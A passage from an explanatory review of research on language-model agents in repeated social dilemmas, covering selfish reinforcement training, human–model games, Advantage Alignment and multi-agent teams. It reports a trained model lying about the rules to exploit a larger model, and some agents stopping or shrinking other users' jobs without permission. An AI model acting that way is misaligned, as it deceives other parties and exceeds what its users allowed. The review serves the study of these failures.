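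The researchers' own method, which uses a network to discover the learning rule, came first. After each match, the network updates the agent's policy using only the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves. By the end of the agent's games with an ordinary learner, the learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and the agent in only 16%. When the researchers reran the games with the agent playing its final policy in every match, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so the changes in the agent's policy over time had drawn the learner into cooperation. Two copies of the agent cooperated with each other in nearly all of their final rounds.

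Meulemans and colleagues describe this pattern, and the agent had trained with a mixture of copies, ordinary learners and fixed strategies. But when two copies played each other in training, Lee and colleagues gave each the average of their points. Because the copies shared a reward in those games, their cooperation is weak evidence about what selfish agents would learn.

The results in Chicken fit the extortion account better. M-FOS and another shaping method, SHAPER, had trained for the tournament only against ordinary learners, which can learn to give way. Both learned to drive straight ahead, and they had the two lowest scores of all when each played a copy of itself.

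In Coins, the discovered rule was almost identical to an ordinary policy gradient and did no shaping. Lee and colleagues suspect that the form they gave the rule was too restrictive, since it could only shrink the ordinary update or reverse its direction.

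## Language models trained on their own reward

A language model starts with habits learned from human writing, whereas most of the learning agents described so far started with random networks or nearly uniform tables. That writing includes a great deal about fairness, promises and the prisoner's dilemma. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people do well in repeated games because they learned to cooperate long before the experiment. If so, a language model might have learned enough from text to keep cooperating where other learners end up defecting.

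In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models to maximize their own points in three social dilemmas. The models lost their cooperative habits during training. Those habits also differ from people's in ways that help explain why they did so little to keep the models cooperating.

### Models and people before training

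Language models with no special training for these games often cooperate, but some do so far more than others. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games with one another and against fixed strategies. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso compares these rates with an average of about 37% for people, but that figure comes from prisoner's dilemmas played once, while the models played for several rounds.

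Cooperation rates also change unpredictably between model generations, so one model's rate is a poor guide to its successor's. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

The models also behaved very differently in a known last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Experienced human players in the experiments by Embrey and colleagues cooperated only 3% or 4% of the time in the last round, which is much closer to Gemini's rate than to Claude's.

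More importantly, people and models differ in what makes them cooperate. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round, which reveals its memory-one strategy directly. They used payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and varied the chance that the game ends after each round from 1% to 50%. This increase raises the basin of attraction of always-defect from 0.005 to 1, which would lead most experienced people to switch from cooperating to defecting. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 each kept the same strategy throughout, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative.

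Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found a similar lack of response in smaller models. In an earlier experiment, people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen-2.5-7B, which Piche and colleagues used for most of their experiments, cooperated in all 100 rounds under both conditions. Its partner never defected either, so we can't tell from this test whether it would have retaliated.

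Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that eight of eleven open-weight models made contributions close to people's in the first round of a public goods game, but none matched people's contributions at the end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that punishment raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' by between 0.25 and 2.32.

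Small changes to the prompt can affect cooperation as much as the rules of the game do. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. When Pal and colleagues added an instruction for each model to maximise its own points, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always, although the original prompt had already defined their reward as their total points.

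Reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated about 60% less often in a one-round public goods game when it reasoned in five or six steps before choosing. Free riding earns a player the most in such a game, so reasoning may simply have led the model to the most profitable choice. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), however, models built for reasoning also free-rode more than ordinary ones in games where groups could adopt sanctions, and they earned less as a result.

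Language models can still help predict people's average behaviour. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce it across a range of games. However, two players with the same average cooperation rate can respond very differently to a defection, and that response determines whether a selfish partner learns to cooperate.

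### People playing with a language model

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again in ten-round games after its partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes. It also struggled with a game in which people often take turns getting their preferred outcome, because it kept choosing its own preferred option. When GPT-4 played with people, asking it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own led to more joint cooperation.

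A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was a more cooperative partner. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played seven supergames at δ = 0.80, either with GPT-5.2 or with another person. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of supergames and rarely defected first, but it punished defection for longer than people did.

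| Partner | Chat | People's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each supergame | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 8 points lower than with GPT-5.2 |

The experiment did not include pairs of people who couldn't chat. The basin of attraction of always-defect in its game is 0.27, the same as in the New York game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where people cooperated 60% of the time. People may therefore cooperate somewhat less with a silent model than with a silent person, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

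A single conversation removed most of the defection. With chat before every round, people's most common strategy was tit-for-tat against another person and unconditional cooperation with the model. Cooperation was so common that these two strategies are hard to tell apart. But if people do stop retaliating against a partner that seems reliable, a model trained to exploit them could take advantage of this.

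### Three games for training

Piche and colleagues used ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Pal and colleagues used. The prompt did not name the game and called the moves A and B, which made it harder for models to rely on what they had read about the game.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 points to an agent, and both agents can see all the values, which change every round. The agents simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If they claim more of an item than there is, they split it in proportion to their claims. For example, if both claim all ten hats, each gets five. They would earn more over time by giving each item to whoever values it more.

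Trust-and-Split adds private information and messages. Each agent gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors that its partner can't see. Each of the ten coins is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. The game reveals the hands and claims before the next round, so an agent can find out if its partner lied.

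| Claims | Points for the winning hand | Points for the losing hand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winning hand claims the coins | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Both claim all the coins | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |

Each agent has the winning hand about half the time, so two honest agents can average 50 points a round. An agent with the losing hand can gain 5 points immediately by claiming all the coins, but its partner loses 50.

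Cooperation should be easy to sustain in these games. An agent that always claims everything from an honest partner would average 52.5 points, only 2.5 more than it would get from mutual cooperation, and its partner would average 25. The basin of attraction of always-defect is about 0.01 by the formula for a game of ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0.06, the same as in a game where Kasberger and colleagues found that people cooperated 89% of the time.

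### What selfish training does

The researchers trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against a copy of itself and learned from only its own points, through a policy-gradient method that runs several games with the same random hands or item values. The method compares the points earned after a move with the average at the same stage in the other games.

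Every model ended up at the greedy payoff in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above it and drifted down. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better before falling to the greedy payoff, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to it. The researchers found no difference when they used random game lengths instead of ten rounds, so the fixed length was not the reason.

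In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents still told each other the truth about their hands, but then claimed all the coins. They stayed honest because honesty did not reduce their reward. When a partner claims everything regardless of the message, an agent gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth.

The policy-gradient argument given earlier suggests why the models' initial cooperation offered so little protection. A model that cooperates with everyone gives its partner no more reason to cooperate than a random player does. To protect cooperation, a model would have to start out retaliating enough against defection and keep doing so throughout training.

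*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* found the same failure with a different learning algorithm and two separately trained copies of a small Gemma model. The copies often cooperated at first but ended in mutual defection in all five runs, each earning exactly 1 point per round. Changing the letters that stood for the two moves was enough to shift the model's initial probability of cooperating to about 25%, 50% or 75%.

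In the same study, one agent learned to shape how the other learned. The method, ShapeLLM, gives the shaping agent a written summary of earlier games in its prompt and updates its policy only after its partner has learned from five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaping agent earned 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10, less than the 1 point the partner could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The partner was therefore still cooperating with an agent that almost always defected. One possible reason is that the partner had almost stopped trying defection, so it couldn't learn that defection had become better. Starting with a more cooperative partner did not prevent this exploitation.

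Shaping can also help both agents. When the researchers raised the shaping agent's reward for mutual cooperation above its other payoffs, every run ended in cooperation, and the ordinary learner earned 2.86 points instead of 1. In a stag hunt, pairs of ordinary learners usually settled on the safe choice and averaged 1.30 points, while a shaping agent and its partner earned 3.96 each without any change to the payoffs.

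### Exploiting a larger model

Selfish training does more damage when the partner stays cooperative. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to maximize its own points in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, and the gap between their scores kept growing.

The smaller model did this partly by lying about the rules. For example, when it had scissors against rock, a losing hand, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In one conversation the researchers examined, its reasoning dealt with the arithmetic of the split and did not consider whether its partner might be lying.

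Agents trained against copies of themselves had stayed honest, so the lying depended on a partner that believed it. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, and higher effort might have made the lies less effective. They found a similar pattern with GPT-5 Nano, also at low reasoning effort, though in only one training run. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest cooperation rate of the 25 models Affonso tested. A model that rarely cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore still be easy to exploit in a game that involves language.

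### Teaching language models to reciprocate

Training agents on the sum of both players' points solves the problem only if all agents are trained this way. In Trust-and-Split, these agents earned 49.9 points each when they played each other, almost the maximum. When they played agents trained only on their own points, they earned 17.5 and the selfish agents earned 50.6.

Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent more inclined to help its partner after doing well and less inclined after doing badly. Each agent played about half of its training games against earlier versions of itself and the rest against the current version. The table shows the results in Trust-and-Split, averaged over eight training runs.

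| First agent trained with | Second agent trained with | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of points | Sum of points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of points | Own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of points | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |

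A selfish agent earns 50.6 when paired with an agent trained on the summed reward, slightly more than that agent earns with another of its kind. When paired with an Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish agent earns only 30.0, well below the 41.6 that an Advantage Alignment agent earns with another of its kind. The owner of a selfish agent facing Advantage Alignment agents would therefore do better to switch to Advantage Alignment. But Advantage Alignment agents are still self-interested, and they took more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators.

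A new selfish agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because the frozen agent punished greed and then returned to cooperation. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, but not reliable cooperation in the two splitting games.

The next table shows the average reward when two agents of the same kind played together, with parts of the method removed.

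| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between games with the same random seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in every run, even though they still played against earlier versions of themselves. By contrast, Weis and colleagues' independent learners came to cooperate when they faced varied partners, but many of those partners were fixed strategies that responded to cooperation. Earlier versions of an agent that has never learned to reciprocate probably give a selfish learner much less incentive to cooperate.

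The added term also needs the right weight. Agents become greedy if the weight is too small, but if it is too large, training can favour moves that lower an agent's own points, because the term multiplies the two players' advantages and two negative advantages give a positive product.

Even with well-chosen weights, two of the eight runs in each splitting game ended at or near the greedy payoff. If those two runs earned 27.5 points in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 understates how well the method does when it works. The researchers say the bad runs occurred because the probabilities the model used to generate text stopped matching those used in training, which made the updates unreliable and caused the model's language to deteriorate.

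Piche and colleagues also tried the method on Olmo 3, a model from another family, using the same settings as for Qwen. All three runs failed after about 400 steps, when the model began producing malformed text. Better settings might fix this, but the successful results so far come from one model family and two-player games. The trained agent no longer needs its partner's rewards, but two competing companies would still have to share or estimate these rewards during training.

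### Separate agents for separate users

Agents can also do badly together without any training on the game. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The agents received instructions from their users but no further training, so the study concerns separate interests rather than reinforcement learning.

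The table gives results for two Anthropic models as percentages of the best possible outcome. The agents in the teams could message one another.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

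In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did. Teams of models from OpenAI and Alibaba, tested in some of the settings, also generally did worse than single agents.

The main problem with the computing budget was inaction rather than over-harvesting. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI and Alibaba models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, which looks more like defection. But runs where this happened usually had better group results than other runs of the same scenario, so it does not explain why teams did worse.

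Part of the gap comes from differences in information rather than conflicting interests, because a single agent sees every user's request. In the clinic, the gap for three of the five models was at most four percentage points when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, but grew to between 15 and 36 points when the facts arrived in several calls. In the group bookings, a user's request nearly always reached the agent that made the booking, but that agent often paid before reading it.

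The remedy therefore depended on the problem. Blocking payment until an agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 bookings, while rerunning them unchanged fixed 46%. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, above the single agent's rate without those instructions. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to put the most valuable jobs first. Claude teams of four and eight then did better than a single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. Agents that meet by chance in a shared workspace may not have a lead agent.
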